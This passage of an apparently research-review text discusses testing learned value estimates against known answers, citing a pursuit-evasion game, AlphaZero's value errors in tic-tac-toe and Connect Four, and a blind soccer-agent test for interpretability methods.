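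Other equation-trained networks have done much better. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) compares one with a solution computed on a grid, for a pursuit game described by only two numbers, the players' distance from each other and the evader's energy advantage. The network's estimate of the volume of the set of states from which the evader loses was off by 0.11%. Because this compares only the size of the set, it can miss errors in the values inside it. Grids also become impractical as the number of variables grows, and for larger problems, with up to 50 variables, the paper checks the predictions against rollouts instead. *MADR* (2025) notes that errors in learned solutions of two-player games also tend to accumulate as the time horizon grows.

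Grupen and colleagues' board-game experiments are a closer match for a critic trained by self-play. They compared AlphaZero's value for every legal tic-tac-toe position with the exact result under perfect play. About 4% of positions had a squared error above 3, where predicting a certain loss in a won position gives an error of 4, even though the program played perfectly with search. The errors were largest in positions that it had rarely or never visited in training, where they averaged 1.44. In Connect Four, they made AlphaZero play its worst-rated moves to reach unusual endgames, and found 52,768 positions with an error above 1. The average error in these positions was 2.36, which is not typical of Connect Four because they kept only the positions that the network got wrong.

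Experimenters can use games with known answers to test the interpretation procedure as well as the critic. Poupart and colleagues call for standard ways to evaluate interpretability methods. To test a claim that soccer players move to receive passes, for example, an experimenter could train one team under normal rules and another under rules that make every pass between team-mates go out of play. The experimenter would then apply the whole procedure to both teams without knowing which is which. If the experimenter concludes that the second team's players also move to receive passes, the procedure is at fault, and its result for the first team can't be trusted either.
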